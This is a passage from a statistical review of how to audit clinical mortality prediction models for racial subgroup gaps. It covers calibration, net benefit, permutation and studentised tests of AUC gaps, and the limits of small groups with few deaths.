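The simplest check is mean calibration, which compares the number of deaths in a group with the number the model predicted, but it is too coarse to use alone. If the death rate in the invented two-group example is 15%, the average predicted risk is 43% in A, nearly three times the true rate, and 13% in B, which is about right. But in B the model gives a 30% risk to patients who all die and a 10% risk to patients who all survive. To see this problem, an auditor would need a calibration plot, which compares predicted and observed risk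 at each level of the score.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* focuses on calibration when comparing groups, but states that the choice of metric depends on the intended clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues, who assessed 32 performance measures, consider it essential to report both AUC and a calibration plot, along with a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome.

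### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a model does when staff act on every score above a threshold. It gives credit for each death the model flags and subtracts a penalty for each survivor it flags:

net benefit = (deaths flagged − w × survivors flagged) ÷ number of patients, where w = threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

The threshold determines the penalty, w. If staff are willing to act at a risk of 25%, they accept three unnecessary alerts for each useful one, so w is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third. The next table uses two invented groups. The model could rank patients equally well in both, but it underestimates risk in group B, so fewer patients there reach the threshold.

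| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths flagged | 15 | 5 |
| Survivors flagged | 15 | 3 |
| Net benefit | (15 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0.10 | (5 − 1) ÷ 100 = 0.04 |

The model's net benefit per 100 patients is equivalent to correctly flagging ten deaths with no false alarms in A, but only four in B. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) recommends comparing a model with the better of two policies, acting on everyone or acting on no one. Acting on everyone has a net benefit of −0.07 and acting on no one has a net benefit of 0, so the model helps both groups, but it helps A more.

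Ordinary net benefit has a flaw when an auditor compares groups. If staff act on no one, it is 0 in every group, even if one group has three times as many deaths. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by putting the death rate back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − death rate + λ × net benefit

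Here λ is the effectiveness of the intervention, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). Suppose the death rate is 10% in one group and 30% in another. With no model, the subgroup net benefits are 0.90 and 0.70. If a model has a net benefit of 0.04 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, and the treatment is half effective, the subgroup net benefits rise to 0.92 and 0.76. Both groups gain, and the gap between them narrows from 0.20 to 0.16. The measure is also collapsible, so its overall value is the average of the group values, weighted by group size.

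Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the idea on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, using a model to refer people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. Without any programme, the subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 people in the White group and 9,380 in the Asian group. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group, and the group's net benefit was 32 lower than with the model that included it. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only because unnecessary referrals harmed both groups. An auditor who judges models by their AUC gaps could likewise favour a harmful change, since a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group with the highest AUC.

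For mortality scores, λ is hard to choose. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest using the proportion of bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. That might suit alerts meant to get patients into intensive care sooner, but it doesn't suit goals-of-care conversations, which are meant to find out what the patient wants. A hospital using a score for such conversations would have to put a value on them another way.

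A good overall net benefit can also hide harm to one group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, where the model's overall net benefit is 0.4693, slightly better than the 0.4667 from treating everyone. The model is worse than treating everyone in one group and better in the other. Patients in the group where it does worse also have more to gain from treatment, at 60 points of quality of life for each correctly treated patient against 45 in the other group. When this difference is included, treating everyone comes out slightly ahead. Calculating net benefit for each group would reveal the harm, but that also requires enough patients. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier advice to demand compelling evidence before drawing different conclusions for different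 groups.

### What within-group AUC can still detect

Net benefit requires a threshold, but a researcher auditing a public database may not have one, and hospitals choose different thresholds. For this reason, *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the gap in group AUCs as its main fairness measure.

An unsuitable threshold can make a poor model look fair. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluated ways of adjusting mortality models in MIMIC-IV to treat groups more equally. One of them, reweighting the training data, brought the rate of false alarms close to zero in every ethnic group, which would seem an improvement if judged alone. But the typical share of deaths the reweighted model caught fell to between 15% and 45%, depending on the group, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other adjustments.

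A stronger defence of within-group AUC is that it detects a failure that calibration misses. Suppose a model gives every Asian patient the same risk, equal to the death rate among Asian patients. It is perfectly calibrated in that group, but its AUC there is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding which of those patients need attention. This can happen to a lesser degree when the inputs carry less information about one group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of abdominal ultrasound, where measurements are more distorted in obese patients. Recalibrating the scores cannot fix this, so the hospital needs better inputs or a different model.

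In the sepsis audit, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.49 for Asian patients, which would be a failure of this kind if the result is real. Mean calibration could still have been excellent in that group, so checking it might not have revealed the failure. Net benefit could have revealed it, but only at a threshold someone had chosen.

An auditor can report several measures together. The *KAISEN* procedure calculates AUC, calibration error and error rates for each group, but Roy and colleagues treat the AUC gaps as descriptive and reserve their permutation test for a gap in error rates. The drawback of reporting everything is that an auditor who tries enough measures can find a disparity in almost any model. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the fairness measures proposed for clinical models. According to *Fairness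 Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, the published version of the review counted 63 measures in 42 publications, and many of the measures lacked clear clinical validation.

### Choosing a measure by the decision

The choice of metric should depend on how staff will use the score. If a physician gets a message whenever the predicted risk exceeds 25%, the audit should check each group's calibration around 25% and net benefit at that threshold. If a doctor quotes the risk to a family, calibration matters across the whole range.

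When a charge nurse has three experienced nurses to assign on a ward of 84 patients, the ranking of all the patients together matters, so the cross-group AUCs matter too. An auditor can also count how many of each group's deaths occur among the patients who get the extra attention. The groups compete for this attention because places are limited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this problem in lung cancer screening, with scans for only 3% of people. Among the best available ways of allocating the scans, total benefit varied by 0.8 per 10,000 people, but benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A hospital with limited places may therefore be able to help the worst-off group considerably while giving up little total benefit.

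Within-group AUC is useful for a narrower set of decisions. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider averages of within-group AUCs appropriate when staff use the ranking only to compare patients in the same group. Few hospitals rank patients separately by race, but some serve patients who nearly all belong to one group, so the AUC within that group covers almost every comparison staff make. Within-group AUC also helps a developer decide whether a model's inputs are good enough for a particular group. The sepsis audit is closest to this use, since its classifiers guided no one's care and used only age and two clinical scores. A hospital that wanted to use one of these classifiers for alerts would still need to know the classifier's calibration and net benefit in each group at the hospital's own threshold.

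## Which hypothesis the shuffling tests

Shuffling race labels is an exact test of whether race has any connection with patients' scores and outcomes. Auditors usually want to know only whether the model's within-group AUC is the same in two groups. Race can be connected with scores or outcomes even when the AUCs are equal, because the groups may have different death rates or different scores.

### The strong null and the weak null

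The strong null hypothesis is that scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution in the groups being compared. This requires the groups to have the same death rate, the same distribution of scores among patients who died, and the same distribution of scores among survivors. The weak null hypothesis requires only that the AUCs are equal.

Under the strong null, every labelling is equally likely, so a permutation test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whether a group has 50 patients or 5,000. Chung and Romano (2013) show in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that this guarantee can fail when only the weak null holds, even in very large samples.

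Suppose a model orders 78% of death-survivor pairs correctly among both Hispanic and White patients, so the true AUCs are equal, but 10% of the Hispanic patients and 14% of the White patients die. The Hispanic AUC is estimated from fewer deaths than a shuffled group of the same size would contain, so it varies more from sample to sample. The observed gap will therefore exceed the shuffled gaps too often, and the auditor may report a difference in ranking that does not exist.

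Chung and Romano warn that a test which rejects too often when there is no gap will also do so when the true gap is tiny, and some of those rejections will get the direction of the gap wrong. They also note that a test can reject too rarely and miss real gaps.

Such a test is also unreliable for detecting violations of the strong null, since it can easily miss differences that leave the AUCs equal. DiCiccio and colleagues found both faults when they simulated FairTest, an open-source package that uses shuffling to check whether a model's errors correlate with a trait such as age. In one simulation, the size of the errors depended on the trait but the two were uncorrelated. At the 0.05 level, FairTest wrongly reported a correlation in 75% of the simulated data sets, compared with 4% for the studentised test described below. In another simulation, the aim was to detect any kind of dependence.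 Although dependence was present, FairTest rejected the null in only 1% of data sets and the studentised test in 5%, so both were nearly unable to detect it.

### Why the shuffled gaps can have the wrong spread

After a shuffle, each group is a mixture of patients from both original groups. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that in large samples the shuffled AUC gaps vary as if both groups came from this mixed population. Let V_A ÷ n_A be the variance of the AUC in a sample of n_A patients from group A, and define V_B and V_mix in the same way for group B and the mixed population. Then:

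- variance of the real gap = V_A ÷ n_A + V_B ÷ n_B
- variance of the shuffled gaps = V_mix ÷ n_A + V_mix ÷ n_B

V depends on the death rate and on how much the scores of patients who died overlap with those of survivors. Under the strong null, V_A, V_B and V_mix are equal. Otherwise, the two variances can differ, and adding patients does not remove the difference.

Death rates in the sepsis audit are quite different across groups. Wang and colleagues published deaths by race for all 5,783 sepsis patients but not for the test set, so the test-set deaths in the next table are estimates based on each group's overall death rate. The table uses a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC and assumes a true AUC of 0.776 in every group.

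| Group | Deaths expected in the group | Deaths in a random subset of that size | Standard error in the group | Standard error in the random subset | Spread of shuffled gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7 | 7 | 0.109 | 0.109 | about right |
| Black | 16 | 22 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 14% too narrow |
| Hispanic | 5 | 8 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 20% too narrow |
| Other | 43 | 27 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 23% too wide |

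For a group like the Hispanic patients, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would give a false positive about 12% of the time. For the "other" group, whose death rate was 23%, the false positive rate would be about 2%, so the test would miss more real gaps than it should.

This weakens the audit's Hispanic findings. If the spread of the shuffled gaps was a fifth too narrow, the p-value for logistic regression should have been about 0.10 instead of 0.054. Only one of the nine significant results would remain below 0.05, even before doubling the p-values to allow for the choice of direction. The correction is rough, and it would be unnecessary if eight Hispanic patients in the test set had died instead of five. The Asian results don't need it, because the death rate among Asian patients was almost the same as in the whole test set.

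Differences in the scores can also distort the spread. In the earlier invented example, where group B's scores were all 0.3 lower than group A's, each group's AUC is 1 in every sample, so the gap is always 0. Shuffling mixes the groups, and the shuffled AUCs scatter around 0.75. The shuffled gaps are therefore spread much too widely, which would make a real gap harder to detect. A model that underestimates risk in one group could produce a milder version of this, so poor calibration can affect a test of AUC even when it doesn't change either group's AUC.

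### Studentising the gap

DiCiccio and colleagues' remedy is to divide each gap by an estimate of its own standard error:

S = (AUC_A − AUC_B) ÷ √(v_A + v_B)

Here v_A and v_B are the estimated variances of the two AUCs. DeLong's method estimates them from how much the share of correctly ordered pairs varies from one death to the next and from one survivor to the next. The auditor calculates S for the real data, then shuffles the labels and recalculates both the gap and its standard error. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled values of S at least as extreme as the real one. (The last step of the algorithm as printed counts the shuffles with smaller values and does not divide by the number of shuffles, so an auditor should not copy it literally.)

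Studentising works because, in large samples, S has approximately a standard normal distribution under the weak null, whatever the death rates and scores. The shuffled values of S have approximately the same distribution, because shuffling draws both groups from the same mixed population, so the weak null holds for them too. The test is also exact under the strong null, as a permutation test is for any statistic.

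The method can use any metric. If no formula for the variance exists, the auditor can estimate it with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from each group with replacement and measures how much the result varies. Repeating the bootstrap for every shuffle is slow. In their experiments, DiCiccio and colleagues bootstrapped only the real data and divided all the shuffled gaps by their standard deviation. They found that this gave approximately the same estimates. Sutariya and Petersen save time by using formulas wherever they exist.

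DiCiccio and colleagues tested the approach on false-negative rates, meaning the share of positive cases that a model misses. They simulated two groups of 200. In one, 80% of cases were positive, and in the other 20%. The model missed 10% of positives in both groups, so every significant result was a false positive. Over 10,000 simulated data sets, the tests rejected at the 0.05 level as follows:

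| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Permutation test, gap not studentised | 12.2% |
| Permutation test, studentised gap | 4.9% |
| Basic bootstrap | 10.8% |

The first result arises because shuffling evens out the number of positives in each group. The real groups had about 160 and 40 positives, but after a shuffle each had about 100. As a result, the shuffled gaps had a standard error of 0.042, a fifth smaller than the real gap's 0.053. The same shortfall occurred for Hispanic patients in the sepsis audit, and it would remain in groups of 20,000.

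The basic bootstrap resamples each group separately, so it does not mix the populations. Its false-positive rate should approach 5% as the groups grow, but it was still far from 5% with only 40 positives in one group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, used a related method on chest X-rays. They resampled patients and subtracted each group's actual AUC from its resampled AUCs, which removes any real gap but keeps each group's own spread. Their smallest racial group in the X-ray data had 552 test patients, and the method would be riskier with 56.

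*Randomization Inference* (2024) describes the same remedy for differences in means. In its simulations, the studentised test rejected at approximately the correct rate as the proportion of men in the sample varied.

### The limits of a large-sample guarantee

Under the weak null, the studentised test is valid only in large samples. DiCiccio and colleagues prove this large-sample validity for AUC but don't check it by simulation. In their false-negative simulation, the smaller group had about eight times as many positives as the estimated five Hispanic deaths in the sepsis test set. With five deaths, v_A is a poor estimate. If all five of those patients score higher than every survivor in the group, DeLong's method gives a variance of zero, as though the AUC were known exactly.

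Sutariya and Petersen consider DeLong's method unreliable for confidence intervals when a group has perfect separation or no more than 50 patients, and they use another formula in those cases. The 50 Asian patients in the sepsis audit would fall under that rule.

*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) reports somewhat encouraging results for a simpler problem, testing whether a single AUC equals 0.5. The usual p-values for that test assume that patients with and without the outcome have identical score distributions, again a strong null. In simulations with small samples, one method designed for the weaker hypothesis kept its false-positive rate close to the intended level, while an alternative lost all power in some settings. The software for the better method uses a studentised permutation test when there are fewer than 20 observations. Comparing two AUCs is harder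 because both can be uncertain and the groups can differ in more ways.

### Shuffling deaths and survivors separately

DiCiccio and colleagues also describe a simpler change, in which the auditor shuffles the race labels separately among the patients who died and among the survivors. If five Hispanic patients died, every shuffled Hispanic group has exactly five deaths. For the group in the table above, this would raise the standard error in the shuffled data from about 0.10 to the correct value of about 0.13.

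This version is exact even for small groups, under a weaker condition than the strong null. The scores of patients who died must have the same distribution in both groups, and so must the scores of survivors, but the death rates can differ. Its shuffles also can't leave a group without deaths, unlike some shuffles in the six-patient example.

Roy and colleagues use 5,000 shuffles of this kind to test gaps in error rates. Their data combine three independently generated sets of synthetic patients, so they also shuffle only within each set. That way, differences between the sets cannot be mistaken for differences between groups.

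Shuffling separately within each outcome does not solve the problem of differing scores. In the example where group B's scores are all 0.3 lower, each shuffled group would still mix high and low scores, so the gaps would still be too widely spread. An auditor can combine shuffling within outcomes with studentising the gap. DiCiccio and colleagues do not prove a result for this combination with AUC, but it should work in large samples for the same reason as ordinary studentising. It also keeps the exactness of separate shuffling when the two groups' scores have the same distributions within each outcome.

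### Choosing what to compare a group with

The weak null also depends on the comparison group. Auditors use the whole test set, all patients outside the group, or one other group.

Comparing a group with the whole test set makes gaps look smaller when the group is large. For an ordinary average, if a group contains a share w of the patients, its difference from the overall average is 1 − w times its difference from the average of everyone else. AUC does not follow this rule exactly, but the effect is similar. White patients supplied about 53% of the death-survivor pairs in the sepsis test set. For logistic regression, their AUC was 0.017 above the overall AUC but 0.08 above the patient-weighted average of the other four groups' AUCs.

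This shrinkage doesn't necessarily affect the p-value if the auditor shuffles labels within the test set, because the shuffled gaps shrink too. Only the real gap shrinks with pooling, which Wang and colleagues seem to have used.

Comparing a group with all other patients avoids the overlap and needs just one test per group. For groups defined by several traits, Sutariya and Petersen use a narrower comparison. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, which leaves out younger men and older women.

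However, "all other patients" usually includes several racial groups, so their AUC depends partly on pairs of patients from different groups. Suppose a model ranks patients perfectly within each of three groups, giving each an AUC of 1, but assigns much lower scores to one group. The combined AUC for that group and one of the others can be 0.75, as in the invented example. A test comparing the third group with those two would then show a gap of 0.25, although the model ranks patients equally well within every group.

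Comparing one group with another avoids this because neither AUC includes cross-group pairs. It best suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model ranks patients better within one group than another. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) compared each racial group with a reference group when they assessed models of death after heart transplants. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) reported each group's AUC alongside that of the full test set for a mortality model in MIMIC-III, but tested for significance between pairs of groups.

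Five groups form ten pairs, or four if every other group is compared with one reference group. Using the largest group as the reference adds little uncertainty. In the sepsis test set, the standard error of the White AUC was about 0.02, so the standard error would rise only from about 0.127 for the Hispanic AUC alone to 0.129 for the difference between Hispanic and White patients. This statistical reason for choosing White patients as the reference does not make their AUC the right standard for everyone else. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid choosing a reference by testing the difference between the highest and lowest group AUCs. This takes one test per model, but a significant result does not by itself show which groups differ.

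### Direction, counting and repeated admissions

A one-sided test is valid if the auditor chooses the direction beforehand. A hospital concerned only about whether the model ranks patients less accurately in some groups could test every group for a lower AUC. If the direction follows the sign of the observed gap, as it apparently did in the sepsis audit, the auditor should double the p-value. When the spread of the shuffled gaps is also a fifth too narrow, not doubling the p-value would give a false positive for Hispanic patients about 19% of the time.

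Doubling is also safer than counting shuffled gaps of either sign when a group is small. An AUC of 0.78 can fall much further than it can rise, so chance produces more large negative gaps than large positive ones. Counting both directions together can therefore make a negative gap look more unusual than it is.

The real labelling should be among those counted. If b of w random shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is:

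p = (b + 1) ÷ (w + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this is exact when the shuffles are distinct from one another and from the real labelling. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that most published permutation p-values leave out the extra 1 and are too small by about 1 ÷ w. The correction is tiny with 1,000 shuffles, but it can matter for results near the significance threshold. One of the 13 significant Asian results had a p-value of 0.025. If that came from 25 shuffles in 1,000, the corrected value is 0.026, which doubles to 0.052 and is no longer significant.

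Shuffling also assumes that the records are independent. Wang and colleagues kept only each patient's first admission, so their audit meets this condition. In a database with repeated admissions, the auditor should shuffle race by patient, so that all of a patient's admissions get the same label. Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of repeated records for chest X-rays, where one hospital's test set had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients. Resampling whole patients made the AUC gap expected by chance about 15% larger than treating every image as independent, and it more than doubled the expected gap in false-positive rates. The effect on AUC may be smaller for deaths in hospital, because a patient can die only once and nearly all the repeated records belong to survivors.

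### What stays fixed during the test

A permutation test shuffles labels without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues likewise kept each classifier and its threshold fixed while they resampled patients. The p-value therefore concerns how one trained model's AUC gap might vary with new test patients.

That is what a hospital needs when deciding whether to use that model, but it is not enough to support a claim about a training method. If Wang and colleagues had split the patients differently, each classifier would have learned from different patients, which could also have changed the AUC gaps. The variation among their 16 classifiers does not include this effect, because all of them were trained on the same set. To measure it, an auditor would have to repeat the split, the training and the test many times. Even then, the resulting gaps would not be independent, because many of the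 splits would share patients.

### A recommended procedure

For an auditor who wants to know whether a trained model ranks patients equally well in two racial groups, the following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Before calculating any AUCs, choose the groups, the reference group and the number of shuffles. Use a two-sided test unless only one direction matters.
2. Keep one admission per patient, or keep all of a patient's admissions together throughout.
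3. Count the deaths in each group and calculate its within-group AUC.
4. Subtract the reference group's AUC and divide the gap by its DeLong standard error. With repeated admissions, use a standard error that allows for them.
5. Take only the patients in these two groups. Shuffle the race labels among those who died, and separately among those who survived. With repeated admissions, separate patients who died at any admission from those who never did.
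6. Recalculate the gap and its standard error, and repeat for 10,000 shuffles.
7. Calculate the p-value in each direction with the real labelling included. For a two-sided test, double the smaller one, up to a maximum of 1.
8. Publish the gap, its confidence interval, the p-value and the number of deaths in each group, and state exactly what was shuffled.

The fourth step needs a rule for groups with perfect separation, where the estimated variance may be zero. The auditor should choose that rule in advance and apply it to both the real and the shuffled data.

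### What a simulation would have to show

The procedure relies on a large-sample result, and a simulation could show whether it works for groups as small as those in the sepsis audit. The simulated data would need the same group sizes and death rates, including about five deaths among 56 patients. They would also need equal AUCs in every group but different score distributions, because that is when the tests disagree.

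Lotfinia and colleagues checked their test by shuffling recorded race among real patients 100 times and counting false positives. This is a useful check on resampling methods, but it cannot show which permutation test to choose, because shuffling race makes the strong null true and every correctly implemented permutation test then passes.

A more informative simulation would begin with differences in death rates alone, then shift one group's scores, then change their spread. Each simulated data set would go through ordinary shuffling, separate shuffling, the studentised versions of both, DeLong's test and a bootstrap. With 10,000 data sets per scenario, the estimated false-positive rate would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A suitable two-sided test should have a false-positive rate close to 5% in every scenario, with false positives split about equally between the two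 directions.

Only the tests that pass should be compared for power, using data with real gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 added. Otherwise, a test could appear more powerful because it rejects too often. If no test keeps its false-positive rate near 5% for a group with five deaths, an auditor should publish the AUC and the number of deaths for such a group without a p-value.

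## What a group with few deaths can show

A group's AUC can be calculated by finding, for each patient who died, the share of the group's survivors who had a lower score, and then averaging those shares. One badly ranked death barely changes the average in a group with 200 deaths, but in a group with six, each death has a sixth of the weight.

Six of the 50 Asian patients in the sepsis audit's test set almost certainly died. Wang and colleagues did not publish the count, but it can be worked out from the AUCs they published. Six deaths and 44 survivors form 264 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Tied scores count as half a pair, so the group's AUC must be a whole or half number divided by 264. The AUCs of all 16 classifiers fit this to within rounding (logistic regression's 0.4886 is 129 ÷ 264), and no other plausible number of deaths fits them all. The 14.5% death rate among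 all 179 Asian patients in the study would have given an estimate of about seven. The same method gives six deaths among the 56 Hispanic patients, compared with five estimated from the group's death rate. With six deaths, the spread of the shuffled gaps for Hispanic patients was about an eighth too narrow instead of a fifth.

### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUC and the two counts:

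variance = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (v − 1)(Q2 − A²)] ÷ (d × v)

- A is the true AUC, d the number of deaths and v the number of survivors.
- Q1 is the chance that two random patients who died both scored higher than one random survivor. It is approximately A ÷ (2 − A).
- Q2 is the chance that one random patient who died scored higher than two random survivors. It is approximately 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

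For an AUC of 0.78, Q1 is 0.639, Q2 is 0.684 and A² is 0.608. With six deaths and 44 survivors, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.17, 0.15 and 3.23. Dividing their sum by 264 gives a variance of 0.0135, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.116.

The third term makes up 91% of the total. Divided by d × v, it is roughly (Q2 − A²) ÷ d, so it shrinks only when there are more deaths. More survivors hardly help:

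| Deaths | Survivors | Standard error at an AUC of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | 0.116 |
| 6 | 88 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 44 | 0.084 |
| 260 | 1,540 | 0.018 |

Even with an unlimited number of survivors, six deaths would leave a standard error of 0.112.

The approximations for Q1 and Q2 assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave nearly the same standard errors. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method on 40 data sets from drug discovery. The two agreed closely, and differed most in the two data sets with the fewest positive cases (eight and 16). DeLong's estimate is very uncertain with so few cases, so the simpler formula may be the safer choice there.

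In the sepsis audit, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.49 among Asian patients, 0.29 below its overall AUC of 0.78. If two of the six patients who died moved from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top, the AUC would rise by 0.33, which is more than the gap. The rough 95% interval around 0.49 runs from 0.24, far worse than chance, to 0.74, only slightly below the overall AUC. A seventh death would change little. The standard error at an AUC of 0.78 would be 0.11, moving two deaths would change the AUC by 0.29, and the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.72.

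### Where the normal approximation fails

An interval of two standard errors on each side assumes that AUC estimates follow a normal distribution. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that the distribution is skewed towards 0.5, and more so as the true AUC approaches 1. To judge when this matters, they convert the data into an equivalent number of independent pairs. The 264 Asian pairs are far from independent, because they all involve the same six deaths. At an AUC of 0.78, they are equivalent to about 13 independent pairs. The model would misorder about three of those 13, fewer than the minimum of five in Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb.

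In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) found that with 20 patients in each outcome group and a true AUC of 0.9, three common 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval calculated on the logit scale, which stretches out values near 0 and 1, contained the true value close to 95% of the time in most settings, but fell slightly short when one outcome was nine times as common as the other.

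If the Asian AUC had been 0.78, the ordinary interval would have run from 0.55 to 1.01, even though an AUC can't exceed 1. The logit interval would have run from 0.48 to 0.93. At the observed AUC of 0.49, the choice matters less, because the logit interval is 0.26 to 0.72 and the ordinary one is 0.24 to 0.74. A logit interval can't be calculated when the AUC is exactly 1, which can easily happen in a group with two or three deaths.

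Permutation tests do not assume a normal distribution. For the logistic regression model's AUC gap for Asian patients in the sepsis audit, a normal approximation to the shuffled gaps gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.004, while Wang and colleagues' shuffles gave 0.010. The p-values probably differ because the estimates are skewed and some shuffled groups contain only three or four deaths.

### The minimum detectable gap

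A two-sided test at the 0.05 level finds a gap significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold:

minimum detectable gap ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For the Asian patients, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.116, or about 0.33 (0.30 with seven deaths). A gap that large would take a good model down to chance or worse. A smaller gap can still be significant, as the observed 0.29 was, but that takes some luck.

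*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes a similar calculation for another measure, the share of a group that gets a negative prediction. For each group size, it finds how extreme that share must be for a test to show that the group is disadvantaged. In a group of a few people, even a very large disparity may not be enough.

To detect a gap of 0.05, an auditor needs a standard error of about 0.018. At a death rate of 14.5%, reaching that standard error takes roughly 1,800 patients from the group, including 260 deaths. If only 5% of patients died, it would take about 5,000 patients but still about 250 deaths. Asian patients made up 3.1% of the sepsis cohort, so a test set with 1,800 of them would need about 58,000 patients in total, ten times as many as the whole study had.

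These figures treat the AUC used for comparison as known exactly. The White AUC in the sepsis audit had a standard error of about 0.02, so even with an unlimited number of Asian patients, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.06. With two groups of equal size, detecting a gap of 0.05 would require about 3,500 patients in each.

The number of patients needed to detect a gap of a given size also depends on how high the two AUCs are. For a one-sided test with 80% power, Hanley and McNeil calculate that distinguishing an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.80 requires 158 patients with the outcome and 158 without it in each group. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.90 requires 110 of each.

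### Why significant gaps from small groups are too large

With a standard error of 0.116, an estimated gap must exceed 0.23 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.10, any significant estimate is more than twice that size. The next table shows how often a group like the Asian patients would produce a significant result, and the average size of the significant gaps that are in the same direction as the true gap.

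| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 14% | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 41% | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 73% | 0.35 |

When the true gap in AUC is 0.05, about one in eight significant results has the wrong sign, so the group with the lower AUC appears to have the higher one.

If the true Asian gap were 0.10, an estimate that passed a significance test would typically be about 0.29, which is the gap reported. A true gap of 0.30 would produce an estimate near 0.29 more often, so the audit is evidence for a larger gap over a smaller one. But a very large gap in ranking would be surprising for a model whose inputs are age and two standard clinical scores, and an auditor who thinks so should expect a repeat of the study to find a smaller gap.

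Picking out the group with the largest gap causes the same problem, even without a significance test. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies groups for whom equally good models give conflicting predictions. It had adequate statistical power for 75% of the groups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The highest estimate came from a group with a very uncertain result. In the synthetic data that Roy and colleagues used to test *KAISEN*, the largest gaps were between groups defined by two traits, such as race and insurance. The smallest of these groups had 30 to 45 patients, and Roy and colleagues did not test their gaps for significance or claim them as findings.

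### Why a non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

With logistic regression, the AUC gap for Hispanic patients just missed significance (p = 0.054). The AUC for these patients was 0.57, with a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.82. The data are compatible with a model that predicts mortality slightly better for Hispanic patients than for everyone else, and with one that does worse than chance for them. Hanley and McNeil accept a conclusion of no difference only if the study was large enough to detect the difference in question.

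In *KAISEN*, Roy and colleagues compared groups on 15 traits in each of 16 synthetic disease tasks. They measured the gap in equalised odds, which is the larger of the differences between groups in two rates, the share of true cases a model catches and the share of other patients it wrongly flags. The gap for age averaged 0.113 and was not significant in any task. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, and they put the minimum detectable gap at 0.33. They conclude that the audit cannot show whether the disparity is absent or merely too small for the test to find.

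They recommend publishing three figures beside every gap: the number of positive cases in the smallest group, the minimum detectable gap, and the ratio of the observed gap to the minimum detectable gap. Across the 15 traits, this ratio predicted the number of significant tasks better than the raw gap did (rank correlation 0.78 versus 0.56). This is expected because the minimum detectable gap is proportional to the standard error of the observed gap, which makes the ratio close to a test statistic.

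The reported minimum detectable gaps are also too large. Seven traits had significant gaps in all 16 tasks, although their average gaps were below the supposed minimum. For disability, the average gap was 0.095 and the minimum was 0.17. This may be partly because the formula treats both groups in a comparison as if they were as small as the smallest group. The true minimum for age could therefore be well below 0.33. An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating a separate minimum for each pair of groups, using both groups' counts. The calculation should also use an assumed AUC rather than the observed gap.

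### Testing for equivalence

To show that two AUCs are close, an auditor has to use an equivalence test, where the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of minus the margin and one against a gap of plus the margin, and claims equivalence only if both are significant. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

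Suppose a hospital decides that an AUC gap below 0.05 is too small to matter. It audits 2,000 Black patients and 8,000 White patients, with 14.5% mortality in each group, and finds that the AUC is 0.01 lower for Black patients. The standard error of the gap is about 0.019, so the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.041 to +0.021. Both limits are within ±0.05, so the hospital can claim equivalence.

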